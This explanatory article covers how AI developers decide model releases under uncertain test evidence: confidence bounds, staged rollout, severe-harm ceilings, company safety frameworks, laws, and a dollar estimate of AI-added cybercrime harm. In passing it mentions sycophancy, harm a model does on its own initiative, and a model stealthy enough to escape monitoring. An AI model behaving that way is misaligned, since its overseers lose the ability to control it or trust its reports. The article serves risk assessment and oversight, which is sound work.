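# Releasing AI models on uncertain safety evidence: severe-harm ceilings and staged rollout

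## What a release decision involves

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about who may use a new model, through what kind of access and under which restrictions. The developer of a large language model (a program trained on text that answers questions, writes software and carries out tasks on a computer) can keep it inside the company, give a few testers access, sell access to screened customers, open it to the public or publish the files needed to run it. Before deciding, the developer tests the model for behaviour that could do serious harm, such as explaining how to make a poison gas or deleting records without permission. The developer has to decide even though the tests leave the true rate of such behaviour uncertain.

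### Small tests and large audiences

Much of the uncertainty comes from the difference in scale between testing and deployment. Test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had more than a billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to CTV News. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million queries, a test of 3,000 queries would miss the fault more than 99 times in 100. A service handling a million queries a day would produce about one such answer daily, by the arithmetic in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026).

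Angell and colleagues also measured how much a tester misses by asking each question only once. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them, without using jailbreaks (wording designed to trick a model into answering). Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on a single try, and to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These models are far smaller than the ones companies now sell. An automated judge also scored the answers, and even one error in several thousand could account for part of the rise. Still, a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing the same request over thousands of tries.

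One response is to forecast the risks of release. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that each test query would draw out the bad behaviour, then extrapolated from the riskiest queries in a set of 900 to the riskiest in a set of 90,000. Of their misuse forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough for a warning, but a developer whose risk limit fell within that range would still not know whether the model exceeded it. Another method, *deployment simulation*, runs an unreleased model on past users' conversations to estimate how often it will misbehave after release.

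### The ladder of options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. A slightly different set of levels is more useful for a company that mostly sells access to models on its own servers.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | The research team, in an isolated environment | Can shut the model down at any time |
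| Internal use | The company's own staff | Can switch it off for everyone at once |
| Selected testers | Outside researchers under agreement | Can end each tester's access |
| Vetted customers | People or firms that have passed a check | Can end access customer by customer |
| Small share of the public | For example, 1% of users | Can move those users back to the older model |
| Everyone | Anyone with an account | Can restore the older model, at the cost of disrupting many people |
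| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy and the hardware to run it | Cannot recall the copies |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. At every step except the one in the last row, the weights stay on machines the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, limit how fast anyone sends requests and close accounts. The developer loses these controls once the weights are public. Solaiman notes that misuse of downloaded models is hard to track and that users can more easily remove content filters. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* adds that anyone considering such a release should allow for the ways a malicious party could modify the model, including by further training. A developer that later finds a dangerous fault can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone delete the old one.

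The other steps can only be partly reversed. Closing an account does not take back instructions that the user has already copied, and weights can leak. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers first and publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release began. The lower steps also carry risk, because a model that can act on a computer can do damage inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, therefore assigns safeguards to each phase: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after external release.

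Developers have non-commercial reasons to release models more openly. Closed models give outside researchers little to examine, and they concentrate power in the few organisations able to build them. Solaiman treats the tension between these drawbacks and the control of risk as the central issue. Holding a model back therefore limits what people can learn about safety, as well as denying them the model's benefits.

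### The terms of the decision

*Exposure* is the number and kind of users, conversations, tools and permissions a release allows. Five hundred accountants using a model that can move money out of client accounts create much more exposure than the same five hundred using one that only answers questions. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for turning test evidence into deployment decisions, makes the general point that a company deploys a whole system, with its tools, permissions and controls, and has to gather its evidence about that system.

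Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran 60,112 scored tests on six leading models, both directly and inside "scaffolds", software that breaks a task into parts and passes them to the model. One of the three scaffolds lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points. In a related experiment, switching the same questions from multiple choice to free answers moved the score by about 5 to 20 points on several benchmarks, partly because the two formats need different scoring. A developer that adds a tool between testing and launch both raises the exposure and weakens its safety evidence.

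A *staged release* increases a model's exposure in steps, with conditions for moving up, holding or going back. Going back often means a *rollback*, which is withdrawing a released version and restoring an earlier one. For example, a company might discover that Monday's update gives reckless medical advice and restore the previous version by Tuesday.

A *severe-harm ceiling* is the most severe harm, or the highest rate of severe failures, that a developer will accept, set before it sees the test results. For a medical assistant, the ceiling might be one potentially fatal dose in 10,000 questions about medicines. Each ceiling applies to a defined set of cases. The most important sets are *critical slices*, groups of cases in which failure does severe harm and which the developer tests and judges separately from the average. Questions about children's doses would be one such slice. If the assistant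 fails 10 of 10,000 test questions, its overall failure rate is 0.1%, but if all ten failures are among the 100 questions about children's doses, its failure rate on that slice is 10%. A developer can make such a slice a *launch-blocking test*, meaning that failure on it stops the release whatever the other results are.

Averages across models can mislead in the same way. On questions testing sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, Gringras found that one scaffold made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Meta's Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Averaging the two results hides most of the effect. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.88. That range is far too wide to settle whether to launch.

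Company policies rely heavily on a different kind of limit, the *capability threshold*, which is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in September 2026 the company judged that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them with nobody guiding each step. Since developers cannot test constantly, they also leave a margin below the threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes choosing test results that show a model is still a set distance below the threshold, measured in computing power or in months.

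A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a harm ceiling is the most harm a developer will accept from its use. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) prefer to rely mainly on capability thresholds, because experts can more easily agree on whether a model has crossed one. That seems right, but a developer also needs a harm ceiling to decide how many people should have access.

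*Safeguards* are measures that limit harm from a model, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and restricted access. If a customer-service model can issue refunds, one safeguard is a check on the company's server that rejects any refund over $200, whatever the model writes. Under Srivastava's rules, a developer may rely on such a check only after measurements show that it works.

### What a clean test result shows

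Suppose a developer runs 300 cases from a critical slice and sees no failures. The true failure rate may well be above zero. A model that failed 1% of the time would still pass all 300 cases about once in twenty attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result therefore rules out failure rates above roughly 1%, but not lower ones. This 1% is the *upper confidence bound*, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level. Over a million conversations of the same kind, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures.

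The calculation assumes that the 300 cases are independent and resemble what users will ask. A developer learns much less from 300 rewordings of one question.

If the ceiling were one failure in 1,000, the 300 clean tests would be an *inconclusive result*, because they would show neither that the model is below the ceiling nor that it is above it. Under Srivastava's method, finding no failures is not enough for a pass, and the claim stays unresolved until the upper bound falls to the ceiling or lower. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) takes the same position on experiments that measure how far a model helps people carry out harmful tasks. A finding of "no significant difference" does not establish safety in these experiments; the researchers have to show that any effect lies within limits they set beforehand. The paper also reverses the usual priorities of behavioural science, because it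 considers overlooking a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm.

A developer with an inconclusive result can run more tests, add safeguards and test again, wait, or release to fewer people. Releasing to fewer people works for harms that add up one by one, since a hundredth of the users should produce roughly a hundredth of the failures. It works badly where one failure could be a catastrophe. Srivastava therefore argues that a restricted release with a grave unresolved risk also needs a proven control that blocks the route to harm, because limiting the percentage of users exposed limits only the scale. This rule follows from the arithmetic, but as Srivastava acknowledges, nobody has yet tested whether following the method as a whole leads to better decisions.

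### Why the ceiling comes first

The developer has to fix the ceiling before anyone sees the results, because afterwards the people choosing it know which number would let the launch go ahead. Suppose a team plans to launch on Thursday, has an unwritten sense that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, and finds three in 1,000. Its members could argue in good faith that two of the failures were borderline, that the test cases were unrealistically hard, or that three in 1,000 is tolerable in a first version. Some of these arguments may be correct, but nobody would have looked for them if the result had been good. Gekker and colleagues want the limits settled while the tests are being designed, when a disagreement does far less damage than during the final assessment.

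The scoring rules also need to be set in advance, because a team that chooses them afterwards could get a model under the ceiling without changing the ceiling itself. Gringras used a language model to judge the answers, then checked the results against a cruder method that looks for key words of refusal. The cruder method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

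Medical researchers have faced the same temptation, and their remedy is preregistration, which means declaring in advance which outcome will decide whether a treatment works. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large American heart-disease trials in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none was preregistered and 17 reported a benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 later trials, all were preregistered and 2 reported such a benefit. Other things also changed over those decades, but 12 of the later trials did find a benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which researchers might have presented as the main result if they had not preregistered.

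Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that national AI safety institutes run a secure register, because a public test plan could reveal dangerous methods.

People who set limits before they have evidence will sometimes set them badly. A test that is too strict holds back a useful model for no reason and, as Gekker and colleagues warn, can undermine the tests' credibility when a real danger appears. In Gringras's own study, the questions first registered as a test of sycophancy turned out not to measure a safety property, and a published addendum replaced them. A fixed limit can remain useful despite such mistakes if changes are made openly. Srivastava proposes that the developer record every exception with a reason, a named approver and an expiry date, and keep the test result on record as inconclusive or failed.

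### GPT-2 and the origin of staged release

Staged release of language models goes back to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Fearing fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, the company published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights). MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. In May OpenAI began to call its plan a "staged release", and it published versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI watched online forums for misuse during those nine months and gave four universities and institutes early access to study disinformation, extremism,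 bias and the detection of machine-written text. In August OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could still change the plan. OpenAI found people discussing misuse but few acting on it, though Solaiman and colleagues concede that the monitoring could easily have missed state-backed groups. Meanwhile outsiders had built similar models, so withholding the largest version gave less protection each month. Each stage also put a bigger model on public download, which OpenAI could not undo. Most staged releases today are different, because the company usually opens one hosted model to more and more people. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI later called its treatment of GPT-2 "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power, and said it had since moved to "iterative deployment", releasing successive systems and learning from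 how people use them.

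## How companies and laws define harm too severe to accept

Most leading AI developers publish a policy on the dangers that would make them add safeguards or hold a model back. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found capability thresholds in nine of them, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The policies began as voluntary promises. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

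Some of these texts set a threshold for the size of a harm, while others specify a dangerous ability or a procedure for the company to follow. OpenAI and California define how bad a harm must be to count as severe, but none of the texts gives the probability of such a harm that would make a release unacceptable.

### How large the harm has to be

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles lesser harms under other rules.

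California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, uses much lower figures. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same figures. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the Californian law and the EU's code of practice. It repeats both figures, but its 50-person threshold mentions only deaths, not serious injuries.

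A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property would therefore be a catastrophe under SB 53 but fall far short of severe harm under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI works with both documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, reserves "catastrophic risk" for the worst outcomes, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and sets no numerical threshold for them. Anthropic addresses SB 53's figures in separate documents.

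### Abilities that trigger safeguards

Companies cannot count deaths before they release a model, so they look for abilities that could lead to deaths. OpenAI tracks three: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, helping to carry out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It adds a risk to the list only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, not possible with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

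OpenAI's April 2025 policy sets two thresholds for each ability it covers. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing danger. In biology, that means giving a person with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. A model reaches "Critical" when it introduces an unprecedented danger, such as enabling an expert to create a new pathogen in the same class as smallpox. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be enough for a Critical model, so its rule was to halt development until it had.

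To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffolds, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. It sets in advance the scores that should raise an alarm. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff chosen by the company's leadership, makes the final finding, which also depends on "holistic judgment". The group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

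Anthropic also lists abilities, but attaches two sets of measures to each. The first set is what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals. The second is measures it believes the whole industry should take, though it writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For a model that could help novices make known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its existing filters, access controls and security. It recommends that the industry have a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard too, but does not guarantee it.

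Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most exact of the four. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI progress ran at twice its fastest earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. Once the threshold is met, the recommendations include internal controls strong enough to restrain the company's chief executive.

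Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached one can go on general release only after an internal governance body accepts a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the safeguards are adequate.

### What the laws add

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with their thresholds and safeguards and to follow it, but it sets no level of risk above which a release is forbidden. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

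The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, requires companies that sign it to divide each major risk into measurable tiers, state in advance how they will judge whether the risk is acceptable, and add a safety margin for the uncertainty in their tests and safeguards. They may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but the code is a way of complying with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Under the Act, the European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

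The company still decides where to set the tiers. In OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the second tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats the High threshold of the company's voluntary policy almost word for word, and the third tier repeats the Critical threshold. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down, and the tiers for it are mostly "exploratory". The most serious tier describes a model so stealthy that monitoring cannot rule out its escape from human control.

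| Text | Fixed in advance | When a model crosses the line | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Size of harm; High and Critical abilities | Adequate safeguards before release, or during development if Critical | Chief executive or delegate | The board |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Size of harm; tiers of ability | No release until safeguards make the risk acceptable | Chief executive or delegate | The board; OpenAI Ireland's board oversees EU risks |
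| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Abilities and uses | The company's planned measures, with published risk reports | Anthropic | No outside body |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Abilities | A safety case before general release | An internal governance body | No outside body |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Size of harm; duty to publish a framework | The developer follows its own framework | The developer | Nobody can block a release; the state can seek fines |
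| EU Code of Practice | A procedure for setting tiers, criteria and margins | No release, or a restricted one, if the risk is unacceptable | The developer | The European Commission, under the AI Act |

### "Sufficiently minimize", worked through

The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to release a model with High capability once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Suppose the model is a chatbot that has reached High in biology. OpenAI first lists the plausible ways a novice could use it to make a known pathogen. For each one, it chooses safeguards, a way to measure how well they work, and an "efficacy threshold" they must reach.

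OpenAI then has to establish at least one of three claims about each route to harm. The first is that users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model. Evidence includes how much effort expert attackers need to break the refusals and what outsiders find through a jailbreak bounty. The second is that monitoring will stop misuse before it does unacceptable harm. OpenAI can test this by staging misuse and counting how many attempts its monitors detect, or by timing how fast engineers close a known loophole. The third is that the people with access can be trusted, for which OpenAI lists identity checks, limits on certain users and a gradual widening of access with careful monitoring. A staged release can therefore be part of the case that a model is safe enough to release.

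Suppose that expert attackers needed 150 hours to find one working jailbreak, that engineers closed it in two days, and that the monitors caught 95 of 100 staged attempts. The Safety Advisory Group can declare itself confident and recommend release, request more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose narrower access or stronger protection. The framework has no published figure for choosing among these options. Two members could both apply the clause correctly and still disagree, one relying on the 95 detections and the other objecting that five attempts got through and that a single success could kill thousands.

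A numerical limit set beforehand would have left less to judgment. Suppose OpenAI had required 95% confidence that its monitors miss no more than 8% of attempts. The observed miss rate was 5%, but with only 100 attempts the upper confidence bound is about 10%, so the result would be inconclusive and the group would have to ask for more tests. The same miss rate over 400 attempts would lower the bound to about 7%, which is under the limit. The group would still need to judge whether the staged attempts resembled real ones.

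The corresponding word in the Frontier Governance Framework is "acceptable". OpenAI weighs the scale and probability of the harm that remains after safeguards, adds safety margins, and writes a justification that includes the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. A good justification for the chatbot might state that it depends on the monitors running on every conversation, so that anyone who later switched them off for a large customer would know that the approval had lapsed. As one such margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This puts the burden of proof on the developer for questions about what a model can do, but there is no equally clear rule for doubtful evidence about the safeguards.

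### The objection that this leaves too much to discretion

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, argues that the document "isn't much of a commitment" without a stated level of assurance for the safeguards. The commentary also points out that only the cybersecurity thresholds trigger safeguards against misalignment, meaning harm that a model does on its own initiative.

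*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical risk tolerance or specified a model capability that would lead them to pause development.

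These scores rate companies' documents, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. The scores also predate Anthropic's current policy and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, neither of which sets a numerical risk tolerance either.

The companies reply that the science does not yet support such precision. Anthropic writes that it cannot currently give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or on which measures will then make it safe. It therefore asks for a strong argument, which leaves room for better methods. It concedes that, as a result, developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good risk assessment.

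This reply is persuasive for the probability of a catastrophe. No past AI-assisted pandemics are on record from which to calculate a rate, and a figure such as one in a million would suggest knowledge that no company has. The reply is much weaker for safeguards, because a company can test them many times. OpenAI's procedure already calls for an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so the company could publish that threshold and the confidence it requires before the tests.

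Numerical limits alone are not enough, however. METR's comparison found that xAI and the coding company Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most others. xAI's framework of August 2025 allowed a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons. An advantage of this limit is that outsiders can check it. But it counts a harmless answer the same as a decisive one, and a user who can ask again after a refusal may soon get an answer.

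### Limits that moved

The companies can revise all of these policies, and often have. Fortune (2025) reported that before April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release a model presenting more than a "medium" risk. The new Preparedness Framework dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in its work in practice, and allowed the release of models rated High if they had sufficient safeguards.

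The change was smaller than it sounds, because the old rating already took safeguards into account. OpenAI used to repeat its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. It now calls this method "flawed", because a model can do well on such a test even when its other safeguards stop real misuse. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately, which should be more accurate. The change also replaced a score that could block a release with a committee's judgement of whether the safeguards are enough.

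The same revision removed persuasion from the list of tracked dangers and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and mostly needed society-wide remedies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that OpenAI is still responsible even if wider remedies are needed. He noted that the earlier text had a Critical threshold for content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief contrary to their own interests. The Frontier Governance Framework of 2026, which OpenAI wrote partly to satisfy the EU code, includes a related category, "harmful manipulation". This category has no defined tiers because OpenAI considers its methods for assessing the risk to be at an early stage and prefers to monitor for manipulation after release.

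Anthropic made a deeper change to its policy. In 2023 it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In May 2025, version 2.2 of the policy still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced that commitment by separating the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Four more versions followed by July, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

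Anthropic justifies the change by pointing to its competitors. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened. The argument has some force because the danger to the public depends on every company's models. But any developer that believed itself more careful than the rest could use the same argument, and outsiders can't easily test that belief.

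### What happens when a rival takes the risk

Several companies' rules take rivals' behaviour into account. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This last condition would still allow OpenAI's safeguards to be only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer.

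Rivals also matter outside the formal clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges any High model, it considers the baseline risk from similar models that other companies have already released. A risky release by another company can therefore make an OpenAI model look less dangerous by comparison, without any public announcement.

Anthropic has promised to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

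In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 7, 2026, the company determined that its model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the rules. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced stricter isolation and monitoring. It kept many Astra workloads paused until they met the new requirements, while others continued. Whether this satisfied the old instruction to halt development depends on whether the new requirements amounted to the missing standard for Critical models.

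### The proposal for shared thresholds

If each company's limits depend on the others', the companies could agree on them together. Writing for OpenAI in September, Lehane (2026) called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. On November 30, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

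They suggested perplexity as a common measure. It scores how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower scores meaning better prediction. Perplexity is attractive because a lab can calculate it precisely, and OpenAI regards it as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. But scores would be comparable only if labs used the same test text, and two models with equal scores could differ greatly in their knowledge of pathogens or in the strength of their safeguards. A perplexity limit would set a threshold for a model's overall capability without defining how much harm is acceptable.

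Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold in OpenAI's proposal would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI did not specify where to set the threshold, who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to a lab that did not. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

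The two companies' other documents are more specific about who should check. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and rule on whether their safety arguments are adequate, with standards-setting bodies or auditors filling the role voluntarily until such oversight exists. Lehane acknowledged that the leading labs "largely set their own rules" and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements with common tests and independent assessment.

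## Calculating a ceiling for cyberattack harm under each form of release

Companies that want to share a limit need a common unit for it. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) chose expected harm, the average damage per year that a model would add, weighted by how likely each outcome is. They calculated it in dollars for cyberattacks, then estimated how it would change if the company kept the model internal, sold it to vetted customers, opened it to the public or published the weights. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found only limited research that puts the risks of advanced AI into explicit measures, so there is little other work to compare this with. Anterola and colleagues warn that most of their inputs are their own estimates, chosen to illustrate the method, and that nobody should use them to decide a release without independent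 checks.

### The equation

The calculation divides cybercrime into pathways, such as phishing or ransomware. For each pathway:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

To isolate the harm AI adds, Anterola and colleagues calculate this product with and without AI for each pathway, then add up the differences. AI could raise any of the three factors. In their main calculation, it adds attempts that have their own chance of success, but doesn't change the harm per success.

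They then multiply the result by an exposure multiplier for the form of release. Public access through an API (the interface customers' programs use to send requests to a model on the company's servers) has a multiplier of 1, so a multiplier of 0.5 would mean half as much added harm. The multiplier for open weights can be above 1, because the developer's controls no longer apply and attackers can build the model into automated tools.

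### The inputs

The baseline of $500 billion a year comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026). The paper reviews 27 earlier estimates, which range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, and builds its own from a British government survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for worldwide security spending. It estimates that individuals lose about $200 billion a year and businesses another $200 billion, and that defence costs about $100 billion more. The 90% confidence interval for the total is $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total includes online fraud as well as hacking, but excludes stolen intellectual property and reputational damage.

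Anterola and colleagues split the $500 billion among ten pathways, sorted by the attackers' skill. They then estimated what public access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six out of ten attempts.

| Attackers' skill | Typical attacks | Yearly harm without AI | Added harm under public access | Multiplier for vetted access |
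|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Phishing, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion | 0.001 |
| Low | Email fraud against businesses, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion | 0.005 |
| Medium | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion | 0.009 |
| High | Unknown software flaws, attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion | 0.045 |
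| Highest | Attacks on critical infrastructure and whole countries | $30 billion | $0.01 billion | 0.09 |

The individual rows are much weaker evidence than the total. Anterola and colleagues chose the attempts, success rates and damages so that the ten products would add up to $500 billion. They also treat the whole sum as damage from successful attacks, although a fifth of it is spending on defence.

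Each multiplier combines the share of attackers who get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can use it, and the chance that monitoring misses them, plus an allowance for leaks. For vetted access, the multiplier is higher for more skilled attackers, because a low-skilled criminal will rarely pass an identity check, while a state's hackers can pose as a legitimate firm.

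Anterola and colleagues took their $1 billion ceiling from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which apply that figure to a single incident, and used it for a year's total harm. A thousand frauds costing $1 million each in one year would therefore reach the ceiling, though each would fall far short of the legal definition of a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and treat the $1 billion as a rough reference point. They also tried a stricter ceiling of $500 million, for which they give no derivation.

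### One pathway in numbers

In ransomware attacks on large companies, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. The calculation uses a baseline without AI of 50,000 attempts a year. Half succeed, doing $4 million of damage each, for a total of $100 billion. In the calculation, AI adds 5,000 attempts, an increase of 10%. Their chance of success is 60%, taken directly from the six completed attacks in ten. The result is 3,000 more successful attacks and $12 billion of added harm under public access.

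This counts only the extra attempts. If the existing gangs also used the model and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, there would be 33,000 successes instead of 25,000, and the added harm would be $32 billion.

| Form of release | Multiplier for this pathway | Added harm, this pathway | Added harm, all ten pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $24 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $12 billion | $67.9 billion |
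| Public API with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted access | 0.009 | $108 million | $320 million |
| Internal use | About 0 | About 0 | Under $10 million |

Anterola and colleagues concluded that, as of June 2026, public access to the most advanced models was above the acceptable range, with or without the usual safeguards. Only internal use was clearly below it. Vetted access is also below the ceiling in the table, but they declined to call it acceptable because its multipliers are guesses about safeguards that nobody has measured. They instead calculated how good the safeguards would have to be. To keep harm under $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. To keep it under $500 million, the figure is about 0.7%. Auditors could test a company against these targets by measuring how often its identity checks admit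 the wrong people, how often users get past its monitoring, and how easily someone could steal an account or the weights.

### How much rests on the authors' estimates

The conclusion about public access holds even if the baseline changes a lot. All the dollar figures are proportional to the baseline, so public access would add $13.6 billion of harm at the bottom of its confidence interval and $135.8 billion at the top. The added harm would fall to $1 billion only if the baseline were about $7 billion, which is less than half the $16.6 billion of losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 alone.

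The estimate of the chance of success is much less reliable. Anterola and colleagues also calculated it by multiplying the chances of getting through each step of a ransomware attack, from breaking in (60%) to making the victim pay (80%). This gave an overall chance of 8.4% instead of 60%. With the lower figure, the added harm from ransomware against large companies falls from $12 billion to $1.7 billion. They left the sevenfold difference unresolved.

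The step probabilities come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), in which Barrett, Murray and colleagues checked their results against outside figures, including the $813 million that victims worldwide paid in ransoms in 2024. In their example, a successful attack does about five times as much damage as the average ransom. At that ratio, the 2024 ransoms would imply roughly $4 billion of damage a year, but Anterola and colleagues assign $155 billion to their two ransomware pathways. Many payments go unrecorded, and large companies may lose more per dollar of ransom, but these factors can't easily explain a nearly fortyfold difference.

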